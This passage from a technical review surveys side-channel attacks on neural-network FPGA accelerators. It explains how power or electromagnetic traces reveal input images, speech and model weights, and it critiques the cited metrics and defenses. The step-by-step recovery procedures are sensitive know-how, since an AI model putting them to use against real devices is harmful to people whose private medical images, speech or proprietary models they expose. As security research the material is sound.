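2. The attacker finds the unused cycle that overlaps most with the pixels filled in so far, and chooses its candidate that best matches them.
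3. After repeating this for every cycle, the attacker adds up the variance of the values proposed for each pixel. A low total means that the candidates largely agree.
4. The attacker repeats the process from each of the first cycle's other candidates and keeps the selection with the lowest total. The final value of each pixel is the average of the values chosen for it.

This greedy method makes the best choice at each step without reconsidering earlier ones, so it may miss the best overall combination. It took 43 seconds per image, after 157 seconds to find the candidates. Building the template took 216 seconds.

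Wei and colleagues tested the method on the 200 images they hadn't used for profiling. The classifier recognized 89.8% of the reconstructions from the 3×3 network and 79% of those from the 5×5 network. When they skipped the reconstruction and averaged all the candidates for each pixel, recognition fell to 15% and 10%, the latter no better than random guessing among ten digits. Averaging candidates that place the edge of a stroke in different positions blurs the edge.

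### Recognition accuracy and pixel accuracy

| Attack | Measure | 3×3 kernels | 5×5 kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Pixels marked correctly | 86.2% | 74.6% |
| Passive | Digits recognized | 81.6% | 64.6% |
| Active, candidates averaged | Digits recognized | 15% | 10% |
| Active, overlapping windows matched | Digits recognized | 89.8% | 79% |

For the passive attack, pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the attacker correctly marks as background or digit. It is a poor measure of whether the attack worked, because about 80% of the pixels in MNIST images are black, so a completely black image would score about 80%. The silhouettes from the 5×5 network score lower than that, yet the classifier recognized nearly two-thirds of them. In the threshold tests, setting the threshold too high reduced pixel accuracy only from 85.6% to 83.3%, but recognition dropped sharply because parts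 of the strokes had disappeared.

For the active attack, Wei and colleagues redefine pixel accuracy as the average difference in gray level (from 0 to 255) between the recovered and original pixels, so lower is better. They report 1.65 for the full reconstruction and 2.98 for simple averaging, and describe the images from both methods as quite close to the originals. They attribute the poor recognition of the averaged images to errors at critical points, especially the edges of digits.

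That explanation is hard to accept if the figures are correct. An average error of 2.98 over 784 pixels equals about nine pixels changing from black to white, which shouldn't reduce a classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 15%. Wei and colleagues may have divided the Euclidean distance between the two whole images by the number of pixels, which differs from the formula they print. In that case, the typical (root-mean-square) errors would be about 46 gray levels for the reconstruction and 83 for simple averaging. An all-black image would score about 3 on this measure, almost the same as the averaged images, which would explain why the classifier could barely recognize them. The recognition figures are therefore better evidence than the gray-level figures.

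Recognition accuracy is also an imperfect measure, because an image can contain a recognizable 7 and still be wrong in many details. An attacker who only wants to know the digit doesn't need an image. Horváth and colleagues trained a classifier directly on electromagnetic traces from a different FPGA and identified the digit 88.6% of the time, without knowing the network's architecture or weights. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* that one sensitive attribute of an input is often all an attacker wants. Their approach requires labeled traces for profiling, which the passive attack does not.

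### How much the attack depends on its setting

Both attackers need to know the network's structure and the image size, and to find the part of the trace that belongs to the first layer. Wei and colleagues call finding the start trivial, and it probably was in their accelerator. A FINN pipeline would complicate the attack because all its layers run at once.

If an accelerator applied several kernels at once, the active attacker would measure their combined power and could not get the separate values that make up the power vector. The passive attacker might do just as well, because processing a uniform background uses little power whichever kernel is applied.

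The passive attack's success depends heavily on the type of image. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail on cluttered backgrounds, and that the drop in the histogram may disappear if the background is small. The attacker would also mistake a large, uniformly bright area for background, because its pixels, like those of the background, don't change from one cycle to the next. MNIST digits mostly avoid this problem because their strokes are thin. Méndez Real and Salvador consider the dataset particularly suitable for the attack, and Liu and colleagues say that researchers have shown silhouette recovery to be effective only on black-and-white MNIST images.

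The active attack also depends on the profiling images, since every candidate is a patch from one of them. Wei and colleagues drew their 300 profiling images and 200 test images from the same dataset, and they acknowledge that the similarity between the two sets helped. They expect an attacker without similar images, or one targeting color images, to need more profiling data. Retraining the network would also make the template outdated, because the new kernels would produce different power vectors.

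The only evidence beyond digits is a single mammogram, resized to 168×84 pixels. The passive attack preserved the outline of the breast. The active attack, still using the template built from digits, also showed the tissue becoming lighter from the edge toward the center, as it does in the original. This supports the argument that a template describes small groups of pixels and can work on other kinds of images.

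But they give no accuracy figure for the mammogram, and smooth shading is much easier to recover than a small lesion. They suggest that an attacker could use the outline to infer which organ the scan shows. That might be useful to an insider at a company that hosts many medical services, but not to an employee of a breast-screening clinic, who would already know which organ was scanned.

Later experiments on other kinds of hardware make it plausible that more detailed images could be recovered. In *Late Breaking Results*, Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026) measured the supply current of an analog chip that computes inside its memory. They reconstructed a grayscale brain scan from the first layer's power consumption, with a structural similarity to the original of up to 0.71, where 1 means identical. Their chip processes each pixel one bit at a time, so they could estimate the bits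 separately, which isn't possible with a line buffer that takes in whole pixels.

Wei and colleagues had warned that their method wouldn't transfer directly to Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which don't use line buffers. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered images from a small commercial TPU by combining electromagnetic profiles with a generative neural network. Such a network can add plausible details that the traces don't contain, so a convincing picture doesn't by itself prove that the chip leaked everything in it.

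## Recovering inputs with a sensor on the same chip

An attacker who shares a chip with a BNN has to measure the supply voltage with a sensor built from the FPGA's own logic, because they can't attach an oscilloscope. In 2021, Moini and colleagues showed that a time-to-digital converter (TDC) is sensitive enough to recover the outline of an input image. Their target resembled the one Wei and colleagues had attacked with an oscilloscope, and they also used a threshold to separate the digit from its background. The network classified 98.24% of the MNIST test images correctly.

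### Turning sensor readings into an image

Moini and colleagues first checked the signal from outside the chip, on a ChipWhisperer CW305 board. Their test image was a handwritten 6 with 125 bright pixels out of 784. The voltage dropped further in clock cycles when a bright pixel entered the kernel's window, and a threshold near 2 millivolts separated the digit from the background.

They then switched to the TDC and recovered the image in five steps:

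1. The TDC takes one reading per clock cycle while the accelerator applies its first kernel, which gives 784 readings.
2. The attacker repeats this many times with the same image and averages the readings for each cycle.
3. A high-pass filter subtracts the average of the previous ten cycles from each value, which removes slow drifts in the supply voltage. The attacker keeps the size of the difference and ignores its sign.
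4. The attacker sorts the results into a histogram, places a threshold where the counts fall off, and marks each pixel as bright or dark.
5. A denoising algorithm removes stray pixels. It looks for an image that stays close to the recovered one but has smaller differences between neighboring pixels.

The attacker learns from the measurement only whether each pixel is likely to be bright or dark. The shades of gray in the denoised image come from the smoothing.

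Averaging reduces noise and also reveals differences smaller than one step of the TDC. On the ChipWhisperer, the filtered values ranged from 0 to about 1.2, so the whole signal was roughly one step. A single reading is always a whole number, but if the true value is 120.3, noise makes some readings 120 and others 121, and their average approaches 120.3 over many runs.

The filter works better on thin strokes than on wide, evenly bright areas. Ten cycles cover about a third of a 28-pixel row, so in the middle of such an area the previous ten readings are close to the current one, and subtracting them leaves little. When Moini and colleagues tried four pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale clothing images, the outlines of a coat, a dress, a pullover and a T-shirt were recognizable, but the texture inside them was missing. The filter may partly explain this, though the threshold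 would have removed most of the texture anyway, since it allows only two brightness levels.

### Results on four platforms

After the ChipWhisperer, Moini and colleagues moved to two ordinary development boards, the ZCU104 and the VCU118, and to Amazon's F1 cloud machines, which used the same FPGA model as the VCU118. The accelerator ran at 50 MHz on the ChipWhisperer, 100 MHz on the VCU118 and 120 MHz on the other two. (Etim and colleagues later gave these clock speeds as 1 to 5 MHz, which doesn't match the settings that Moini and colleagues list.)

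To compare the recovered image B with the original A, Moini and colleagues calculated the normalized cross-correlation:

NCC = Σ(A - Ā)(B - B̄) / √[Σ(A - Ā)² · Σ(B - B̄)²]

The sums run over all 784 pixels. This is the Pearson coefficient used in the attacks on weights, applied to pixels instead of power measurements. A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated images give values near 0.

| Platform | After denoising, sensor beside the accelerator | After denoising, sensor across the chip | Before denoising, sensor beside the accelerator | Before denoising, sensor across the chip |
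|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCU104 | 0.791 | 0.655 | 0.745 | 0.594 |
| VCU118 | 0.738 | 0.697 | 0.678 | 0.646 |
| AWS F1 | 0.716 | 0.547 | 0.671 | 0.426 |

Moini and colleagues also express their best result, a correlation of 0.79, as 79%, which is not the share of pixels recovered correctly. Suppose the original image were black and white, and the attacker found all 125 bright pixels but also marked 75 dark ones as bright. About 90% of the pixels would be correct, but the correlation would be only 0.74, close to the ZCU104 result before denoising. A completely black image would also get most of the pixels right, but its correlation would be undefined because its pixels don't vary.

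The correlations in the table are for one image, the digit 6. Moini and colleagues recovered recognizable pictures of all ten digits, but they judged this by eye, whereas Wei and colleagues had run their recovered pictures through a classifier.

Moving the sensor to the far side of the chip reduced the correlation after denoising by 0.04 on the VCU118 but by 0.17 on F1. Both have the same FPGA, so distance alone doesn't explain the loss. This FPGA consists of three dies in one package, and in the long-distance test on F1 the accelerator shared a die with part of Amazon's management logic. That logic draws considerable power, and Moini and colleagues think it had a modest effect on the image.

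One customer had to run both circuits on F1, but the experiment shows that the sensor works in a data-center server while the provider's own logic runs on the same chip.

### How often the victim must process the same image

Moini and colleagues averaged 100 runs on the ChipWhisperer, 3,000 on the ZCU104 and VCU118, and 6,000 on F1. The 6 became recognizable after about 200 runs. In a shorter version of the study, *Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in FPGAs* by Moini, Tian and colleagues, the correlation on the ZCU104 without denoising rose from 0.19 after 100 runs to 0.61 after 500, 0.65 after 1,000 and 0.75 after 3,000.

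In Moini and colleagues' example of a surveillance camera, 200 runs at 30 frames per second would take just under seven seconds, and 3,000 would take 100 seconds. The image of an empty corridor might well stay the same for that long, but not if someone were walking through it.

Camera noise makes frames of a still scene differ slightly. To imitate this, Moini and colleagues made 6,000 versions of the image of a 6 by randomly flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, measured each version once, and averaged the traces. With a 40% chance of flipping each bit, the correlation on the ZCU104 was 0.80, compared with 0.83 for identical images. Flipping the two lowest bits with 80% probability reduced it to 0.74.

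The correlation fell much further, to 0.63, when they flipped the lowest bit of every pixel every time. Noise can't be the cause, because all 6,000 images are then identical again. But the flip also changes every black background pixel from 0 to 1, and another test shows that this is enough to lower the correlation. Setting the background to 1 reduced it from 0.82 to 0.62 on the ZCU104, while a much brighter background of 50 gave 0.66. Moini and colleagues explain that a background of exactly 0 minimizes activity in the adder tree. MNIST therefore makes the attack look more effective than it would be on most camera images, since few have a perfectly black background. The digits were still recognizable in these tests, however.

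The digit stayed in the same position in all the altered images. If an object shifted by even a pixel or two between frames, averaging would blur it, and strokes are only a few pixels wide at this resolution.

An attacker can also try to strengthen the signal by drawing a heavy, steady current elsewhere on the chip, which earlier research had found makes small voltage changes easier to detect. Moini and colleagues did this by adding 50,000 ring oscillators to the VCU118, away from the sensor and the accelerator to limit heating. The recovered images were clearer for the same number of runs, again judged by eye. AWS's ban on combinational loops would block these oscillators in their simplest form.

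To average thousands of runs, an attacker has to know exactly when each one starts. Moini and colleagues leave the problem of finding these start times to future research.

### Training a network to draw the input

A threshold can produce only a silhouette, but later attacks use trained neural networks to turn voltage readings into more detailed images or sound. *Power2Picture* (Huegle, Gotthard and colleagues, 2023), which Meyers reprints in a thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, recovered images this way. *Talking Traces* (Reibold, Meyers and Tahoori, 2026) extended the method to speech, and in October 2026 Etim and colleagues produced color images at a much higher resolution.

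None of their victims was a BNN, and the number of measurements they needed varied widely.

| Study | Victim | Measurements of each secret input |
|---|---|---|
| Huegle and colleagues | Small image classifier with 4-bit activations | One trace |
| Reibold and colleagues | Two speech recognizers with 4-bit weights and activations | One trace, or ten averaged |
| Etim and colleagues | One filter from a large image classifier, with 32-bit weights | Six captures for a color image |

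It isn't clear whether a BNN would be an easier or harder target for these methods than a network with ordinary weights. Etim and colleagues say binary weights create particularly strong and distinct power signatures, but Moini and colleagues suggest that ordinary weights may increase power consumption because they require multipliers. Neither team measured both kinds of network on the same board.

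Huegle and colleagues' attack has a profiling phase. The attacker runs known images through a copy of the accelerator, records the traces, and trains a network called a generator to reproduce each image from its trace. During training, the program minimizes

loss = MSE(pixels) + MSE(horizontal differences) + MSE(vertical differences)

MSE is the mean squared error between the generated image and the original. The last two terms compare the differences between neighboring pixels, which penalizes blurred or misplaced edges. Huegle and colleagues found that these terms improved the images significantly.

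The victim was a FINN pipeline running at 50 MHz, with five TDCs running at 100 MHz on the same chip. The pipeline runs all its layers at once, so an attacker would struggle to assign each reading to a pixel by hand. The generator instead learns the relationship between readings and pixels from examples. Huegle and colleagues recorded traces on one PYNQ-Z1 board, then recompiled the design and attacked a second board in a climate chamber.

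The original classifier recognized 96.4% of the recovered digits at 25°C, 96.0% at 0°C and 94.6% at 70°C, compared with 98.7% of the real images. Recognition was still 92.8% after retraining gave the victim new weights, so the attacker doesn't need to know the weights. Meyers, in *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, describes this as recovery from a single trace, so the victim doesn't need to process the same image more than once.

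The results were much worse on the larger ZCU104. The classifier recognized 55.1% of the digits when the attacker had profiled a different board and 73.0% when the attacker had profiled the same one. Huegle and colleagues suspect that the sensor readings vary less on the ZCU104.

Recognition accuracy doesn't measure how much of the recovered image came from the trace, because a generator that had only learned to identify the digit could draw a typical 7 for every 7 and still score well. There is some evidence that this generator did more than that. The average structural similarity between recovered and original digits was 0.62, and even the recovered 4s that the classifier got wrong looked close to the particular 4s they came from.

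The generator had still been trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, so it could fill gaps in the measurement with patterns it had learned from them. It performed worse on Fashion-MNIST, whose images vary more. The classifier recognized at most 65.0% of the recovered images, compared with 88.0% of the originals.

### Recovering speech

Reibold and colleagues attacked networks that recognize spoken words. Each recording lasts one second and contains one of 35 words, such as "happy" or "stop". The more successful attack targeted a network that takes a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time. The spectrogram has 80×81 values, about eight times as many as an MNIST image.

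The attack mainly used routing delay sensors instead of TDCs. These also sense voltage through changes in signal speed, but rely on the FPGA's wiring. In a comparison on part of the accelerator, the victim network recognized 70.5% of the words recovered from single traces with routing delay sensors and 60.0% of those recovered with TDCs.

The attacker's network compresses each trace to 256 numbers, then expands these into a rough spectrogram. A diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from examples, can then add finer structure to the spectrogram. Reibold and colleagues tested the attack with and without this step, so their results give some idea of its effect.

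| Board | Traces per recording | Words recognized without diffusion | With diffusion | Squared error without diffusion (×10⁻⁵) | With diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PYNQ-Z2 | 1 | 75.8% | 81.0% | 313 | 293 |
| PYNQ-Z2 | 10, averaged | 78.5% | 81.5% | 288 | 287 |
| ZCU104 | 1 | 55.9% | 62.7% | 446 | 514 |
| ZCU104 | 10, averaged | 68.9% | 73.8% | 669 | 385 |

For comparison, the victim recognized 92.2% of the original recordings, and random guessing would give 2.9%. Most of the recognizable content was present before the diffusion step, which added 3 to 7 percentage points.

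The ZCU104 result for single traces is the most interesting. Diffusion made the words easier to recognize but increased the squared error, so by that measure the spectrograms were further from the real recordings. This is what one would expect if the model sometimes added plausible speech that wasn't in the original. (Structural similarity improved slightly, from 0.73 to 0.76, so the measures don't all agree.)

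Even without diffusion, the attacker's network was trained on thousands of recordings of the same 35 words. To test how much this matters, Reibold and colleagues repeated the training seven times, leaving out a different set of five words each time, and tested on all 35. Average recognition was 74.42%.

The overall loss was small because 30 of the 35 words in each test were still familiar. If recognition of those stayed at 81% and every word had equally many recordings, the five new words must have averaged about 35%. That is far above chance, so the trace evidently contains information about unfamiliar words, but the attack is much less reliable without examples of them to learn from.

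The attack was less successful on a second network, which took the raw sound wave as its input. The victim network recognized at most 35.8% of the recovered clips. The attacker could recover how loud the sound was at each moment but not its individual frequencies.

These figures also depend on a signal from inside the accelerator that marked the start of each run. A real attacker wouldn't have this signal, although Reibold and colleagues point out that a visible voltage drop could serve the same purpose.

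### Color photographs from a single filter

Etim and colleagues tried to recover ordinary photographs, resized to 224×224 pixels. They ran one filter from the first layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, by itself on a PYNQ-Z2 board, slowed it to 25 MHz, and amplified its power signal. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept under favorable conditions.

The filter's output is 222×222 values, and the TDC took about 42 readings for each. Since the TDC took two readings per clock cycle, the victim must have spent about 21 cycles on each value. The accelerator that Moini and colleagues attacked produced one value per cycle, and their TDC could measure each value only once per run.

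One capture covered half an image in one color channel, so a full color image took six captures. The victim had to process the same image at least twice, once for each half. Transferring the data took about 33 minutes per image, which Etim and colleagues attribute to the slow link to their computer.

The attacker can recover color only if the accelerator processes the red, green and blue channels one after another. A faster accelerator would process them together, leaving the attacker with only a grayscale image. For that case, Etim and colleagues used existing colorization software to add plausible colors.

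Measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and structural similarity, the added colors gave no useful information about the victim's photographs. PSNR, the usual measure, is -20·log₁₀ of the root-mean-square error when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Averaged over five photographs, PSNR was 14.25 decibels for the gray images and 14.21 for the colorized ones, while structural similarity stayed at 0.417.

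When the attacker measured the color channels separately, the color came from the chip, but this improved the picture less than one might expect. The better of the two versions averaged about 14.8 decibels and scored lower than a colorized gray image on two of the five photographs.

A score of 14.2 decibels corresponds to an error of about 50 gray levels out of 255. A uniform gray image with the photograph's average brightness would have an error equal to the photograph's standard deviation, which is also about 50 for many photographs. Shrinking each photograph to 222×222 and enlarging it again, without any attack, gave 28.25 decibels, or an error of about 10 gray levels, so low resolution accounts for only a small part of the error.

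In tests with simple patterns, the sensor recovered large black and white areas well, but fine checkerboards broke up and smooth gradients turned into bands.

### Recognizing a photograph from its bit counts

Etim and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that power reveals a pixel's Hamming weight than its brightness. Brightness levels of 127 and 128, for example, look the same to a person but have Hamming weights of 7 and 1.

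A neural network can learn to classify images made of Hamming weights. Etim and colleagues converted ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, into Hamming weights and trained five kinds of network on the result. The networks correctly classified between 58.6% and 74.2% of 50,000 test images. This was a software test with perfect Hamming weights, so it shows only that they contain enough information to identify many photographs.

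Etim and colleagues used real TDC measurements to test nine photographs, chosen for their high or low contrast. Their best network classified four correctly. For each of the six high-contrast photographs, at least one network was correct, but an attacker wouldn't know which one. No network was correct for any of the three low-contrast photographs.

The failures on low-contrast images suggested a defense. Before an image reaches the accelerator, the victim replaces each pixel value with another from a fixed table. The new value must have a different Hamming weight and differ from the old one by at most a set limit of 30, 60 or 90 brightness levels. Of the values that qualify, the table uses the one with the largest ratio of brightness change to Hamming-weight change.

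The rule seems to be the wrong way around. The victim's network uses brightness and the attacker observes Hamming weight, so a good rule would change brightness a little and Hamming weight a lot. With a budget of 30, this rule changes brightness by 29 levels on average and Hamming weight by one.

With that budget, VGG-19's accuracy as a victim fell from 72.4% to 28.5%, while the accuracy of an attacker using the same type of network fell only from 63.6% to 60.6%. ConvNeXt, a newer and more robust network, lost less accuracy as a victim, falling from 84.1% to 73.2%. With a budget of 90, VGG-19's accuracy as a victim was only 2.4%.

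The attacker can also adapt, because the table is the same for every image. Etim and colleagues retrained each attacking network on altered images for three passes through the data. With a budget of 90, the network that benefited most rose from 45.5% to 56.5% accuracy. They don't report retraining the victims, which might also have regained some accuracy, so the comparison may slightly understate how well the defense works.

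Etim and colleagues conclude that a sound defense would need to be random or depend on the input. They also suggest a better rule but haven't tested it. The rule maximizes the change in Hamming weight for a small change in brightness. With a limit of 30 levels on the brightness change, the average change would be 15.6 levels in brightness and 3.5 in Hamming weight.

### Inferring only the category

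An attacker who only wants the image's category can skip the reconstruction and classify the trace. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* had shown this for accelerators built with a closed-source tool. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, tested it on FINN pipelines, where they could change the hardware and see how the leakage changed.

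Liu and colleagues used an electromagnetic probe on the back of a ZCU104 board, so their results don't show what an on-chip sensor would detect. The network they attacked had 2-bit weights and activations and classified CIFAR-10 images. They recorded traces for 10,000 images, used 90% of them to train and tune a classifier that predicts an image's category from its trace, and tested it on the rest. The classifier was correct for 43.8% of the aligned test traces, compared with 10% for guessing.

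They then built the same network in four ways, storing the weights in either lookup tables or dedicated memory blocks and doing the multiplications in either lookup tables or dedicated arithmetic blocks. The classifier was right 34.6% of the time when lookup tables were used for both, and between 38.1% and 39.6% for the other three combinations. Liu and colleagues suggest that lookup tables may draw less power and therefore emit a weaker signal.

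The evidence for this is weak. With 1,000 test traces, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the other three designs are indistinguishable. According to the caption of the setup photograph, the probe was also in a different spot for the design made entirely of lookup tables, which could account for some of the difference.

More folding, and so less parallel hardware, had a larger effect.

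| Folding | Category identified correctly | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.2% | 3,144 |
| Medium | 39.2% | 1,531 |
| High | 26.6% | 241 |

High folding cut the attacker's accuracy to 26.6%, about half that with low folding but still well above chance. It also made the accelerator 13 times slower.

Parallel hardware makes attacks on weights harder because the attacker has to isolate the activity of one unit from all the others. But an input's category can affect the activity of the whole chip, and that overall signal is weaker when fewer units are active at once. Slower designs also produce longer traces, which may be harder to learn from with the same number of examples.

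A classifier trained on one of the four hardware designs was nearly useless on the others, with an accuracy of about 10% in most cases and 15.3% at best. The generator in *Power2Picture* still worked after a recompilation, but the choice of hardware blocks presumably stayed the same. An attacker could profile each likely design in advance and then identify the one in use, since another classifier could tell the four apart with 100% accuracy.

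Liu and colleagues also examined two versions of the network with 1-bit weights, one of which also had 1-bit activations, making it a BNN. They used a t-test to compare traces for one image category with traces for all the others, and found similar leakage in both versions. They didn't measure how often an attacker could identify the category of a single image for either version.

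## From a few weights to a whole network

Dubey and colleagues recovered four binary weights from a network with about 2.9 million, and the attack with an on-chip sensor recovered three. Researchers often assume that an attacker could recover the whole network by repeating the procedure, but few have tried.

Published accounts differ on how far attacks on BNNs have got. Horváth and colleagues criticize most studies for stopping at the first layer, but they exempt attacks on BNNs and credit the one by Ito and colleagues with 100% accuracy. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with that paper, lists the same attack among those that recovered only a few weights from the early layers of small models. Horváth and colleagues also give an accuracy of 99.99% for the attack on the adder tree, but this is the confidence threshold from a test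 on four weights, not the share of weights recovered.

### Exact copies and working copies

An exact copy has the same weights and thresholds as the original, but most attackers would be satisfied with a working copy, which only has to classify inputs as accurately.

An attacker can get every weight of a hidden BNN neuron wrong and still produce an equally good copy of the network. If the attacker reverses the signs of all the neuron's weights and its threshold, the copied neuron outputs -1 whenever the original outputs +1, and vice versa, apart from ties. When the attacker uses these reversed activations to recover the next layer, the weights that multiply them are also recovered with reversed signs, and the two errors cancel. No later layer can cancel a reversal in the output layer, so the copy would consistently score one class incorrectly.

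Scattered errors don't cancel, but a BNN can tolerate some of them. In a hidden neuron with 1,024 inputs, a threshold near zero and products that behave like coin flips, one wrong weight shifts the sum by 2, which changes the output for roughly 2.5% of inputs. Ten wrong weights change it for roughly 6%.

Qaiss and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much harder it is to make an exact copy of a network than a working one. Their main target was an eight-layer image classifier with about 550,000 weights, each a 16-bit floating-point number. The simulated attacker could read the Hamming distance for every partial sum without noise. Even with 150,000 traces, the attacker couldn't recover every weight exactly, but 5,000 were enough to make a copy that matched the original's 84.45% accuracy. This copy was also about as useful as an exact one for crafting inputs that fool the original. For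 comparison, a simulated attack on AES needed fewer than ten traces.

Horváth and colleagues had been more pessimistic. They added random noise to the weights of several networks and found that MobileNet, a compact image classifier, needed a correlation above 0.9994 between the original and altered weights to keep its accuracy above 77.8%. The results probably differ because many errors in the newer simulation affect only the last bit of a weight, while random noise can change a weight by much more. Any error in a binary weight reverses its sign, so a BNN has no equivalent of these small last-bit errors. Neither study tested how many sign reversals a BNN can tolerate.

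### Many units at once

Brosch and colleagues showed that the signal-to-noise ratio falls as more units share an input. They also investigated how many units can run in parallel before an attack on the weights fails. Each unit computes one neuron of a fully connected layer by adding one product per clock cycle to a running sum, and the attacker measures only the total power.

In the noise-free simulation, the correlation for the correct guess falls with the number of units n approximately as

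ρ(n) = a · e^(-b·n) + c

For the eighth running sum, the fitted constants are a = 0.482, b = 0.507 and c = 0.393. The fitted correlation is 0.46 for four units, 0.40 for eight and 0.39 for fifteen. The fit is poor for a single unit, where it gives 0.68 although the simulated correlation is 1 by construction.

The attack fails even though its correlation of 0.39 is more than 20 times the one in the attack on the adder tree. The units share an input, so their power consumption rises and falls together. Wrong guesses therefore also correlate with the total, and with about 15 units, some wrong guesses correlate more strongly than the correct one. Collecting more traces doesn't help, because it only measures the wrong ranking more precisely.

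On a real FPGA, the attack stopped working at about eight units, even with 100,000 traces and a clock slowed to 1 MHz. (Brosch and colleagues say in some places that it fails with eight units and in others that it fails with more than eight.) Even with a single unit, the correct guess for the first two weights had a correlation of about 0.79, only slightly above the best wrong guess at about 0.77.

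This limit is consistent with the successful attack on the adder tree, where roughly 790 registers can switch at once. The tree computes one neuron at a time, and its branches process different pixels. If the attacker chooses the pixels at random, activity in the other branches is mostly unrelated to the target and behaves like noise, which the attacker can average out by collecting more traces.

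FINN pipelines are more like the design that Brosch and colleagues tested, because the processing elements in a layer compute different neurons from the same inputs. The fast MNIST classifier built with FINN computed 4,096 products per cycle in a layer with 256 inputs per neuron, so at least 16 neurons must have been running at once. The slow version computed four products per cycle in that layer, so at most four neurons were running at once. That is below the limit, although the other layers would still add noise.

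Brosch and colleagues didn't test binary weights, which could make neurons harder to tell apart. Suppose 16 neurons start from zero and receive the same pixel, and ten of them have a weight of +1. The total power then fits a guess of +1 better than −1, whichever neuron the attacker is trying to recover. To distinguish all 16 neurons, the attacker has to guess at least four weights at a time, since three binary weights have only eight combinations.

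### Small arrays of multipliers

Two other teams attacked small systolic arrays, which are grids of multiply-and-add units that pass data to their neighbors. Both used 8-bit weights.

*Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis* (Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues, 2021) targeted nine weights in two kinds of 3×3 array. The first weight in each sum was the hardest to recover because the register starts at zero, so for positive inputs, weights of 11, 22, 44 and 88 would all flip the same number of bits.

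In chain CPA, the attacker keeps several of the best candidates for the first weight, uses each to predict the later sums, and then chooses the sequence of weights that best fits the last sum. Keeping four candidates, a sequence of three weights takes 2,304 guesses, compared with about 16.8 million for trying every combination.

Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021), in *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, compared attacks on a single column of three units and on a 3×3 array. An ordinary correlation attack worked on the column but recovered only 30% of the weights in the larger array. They attribute this to several units depending on the same input. They recovered the larger array's weights one column at a time after profiling an identical device whose weights they could set.

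| Study | Array | Traces | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and colleagues | 3×3, wavefront design | 20,000 | All nine |
| Yoshida and colleagues | 3×3, modeled on Google's TPU | 50,000 | Six, with two candidates for each of the other three |
| Li and colleagues | 3×1 | 20,000 | All three |
| Li and colleagues | 3×3, ordinary attack | 460,000 | 30% |
| Li and colleagues | 3×3, with profiling | 40,000 | All nine |

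Méndez Real and Salvador put the attack by Yoshida and colleagues at 100,000 traces, higher than either number in the journal paper. They also note that the FPGA contained only the array, with no surrounding network.

The three uncertain weights show how hard it can be for an attacker to check their results. The attack estimated each weight three times, using different inputs. One set of estimates was correct, at -92, -20 and -104, but the other two were both -23, -5 and -26, a quarter of the true values, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong set. Yoshida and colleagues suggest loading the candidates onto a second device and comparing its outputs with the victim's, but they know of no study showing that matching outputs confirm the individual weights. An attacker checking binary weights would have the same problem with reversed signs.

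An attacker who controls the inputs can also reduce the parallel activity. According to Brosch and colleagues, Gongye and colleagues attacked a highly parallel accelerator and could isolate a weight only by setting every input except one to zero. This should also work in the first layer of a BNN, where a black pixel contributes nothing to the sum. It wouldn't work in later layers, because their input activations are +1 or -1 and can't be set to zero. The method also wouldn't separate neurons that share the one remaining input.

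### Deeper networks

Qaiss and colleagues also simulated attacks on two larger networks, again without noise.

| Network | Layers to recover | Weights | Traces for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so a network's depth seems to affect the difficulty of the attack much more than its size does. Within VGG-11, 500 traces were enough to approximate the second layer, but the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The number of weights matters less because the attacker can reuse the same traces for all of them. More weights do require more computation, and the unsuccessful attack on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 GPU-hours, worth more than $5,000.

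That computation should be much smaller for a BNN, because a binary weight has only two possible values, compared with about 35,000 for a 16-bit floating-point weight between -5 and 5.

Qaiss and colleagues identify rounding as one of two main causes of the difficulty. A floating-point number has a limited number of digits, so adding a small product to a large sum can lose the difference between two similar weights. If a computer kept only three digits, for example, adding either 0.31 or 0.32 to 512 would give 512. In the simulation, the correct weight and its nearest neighbor gave the same result for about half the inputs at the second weight of a kernel, and for nearly all inputs by the later weights.

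BNNs don't have this problem because their sums are integers. Adding a pixel and subtracting it give different results unless the pixel is zero. The two operations can still flip the same number of bits. If the running sum is 5 and the next pixel is 3, the new sum is either 8 or 2, and both change three bits. But the attacker can learn the weight from other images, where the predicted numbers of bit flips differ. Qaiss and colleagues say that integer networks may be easier to attack, but leave the question to future research.

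The other cause is that data vary less in deeper layers. A correlation attack needs data that change from one run to the next, but a classifier gradually discards details that don't help it identify the image, so the choice of inputs matters. In the deeper layers, real images gave much better results than random pixels, even though random pixels fill the borders that MNIST digits leave black. For VGG-11, the attacker also had to look for the position in the image where each weight's input varied most.

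Reduced variation could affect BNNs too, but the size of the effect probably depends on the circuit. If a hidden activation is +1 for 99% of the attacker's images, its variance is about 0.04, compared with 1 for an evenly split activation. On a circuit that leaks individual products, the attacker would therefore need about 25 times as many traces.

A circuit that stores a running sum should be less affected. Even if an activation is always +1, its weight still moves the sum up or down by one, and the earlier sum determines which direction flips more bits, so the attacker can recover the weight as long as the earlier sum varies. In VGG-11, some activations were always zero, so their weights never affected the sum. The attacker couldn't recover those weights but didn't need them to make a working copy.

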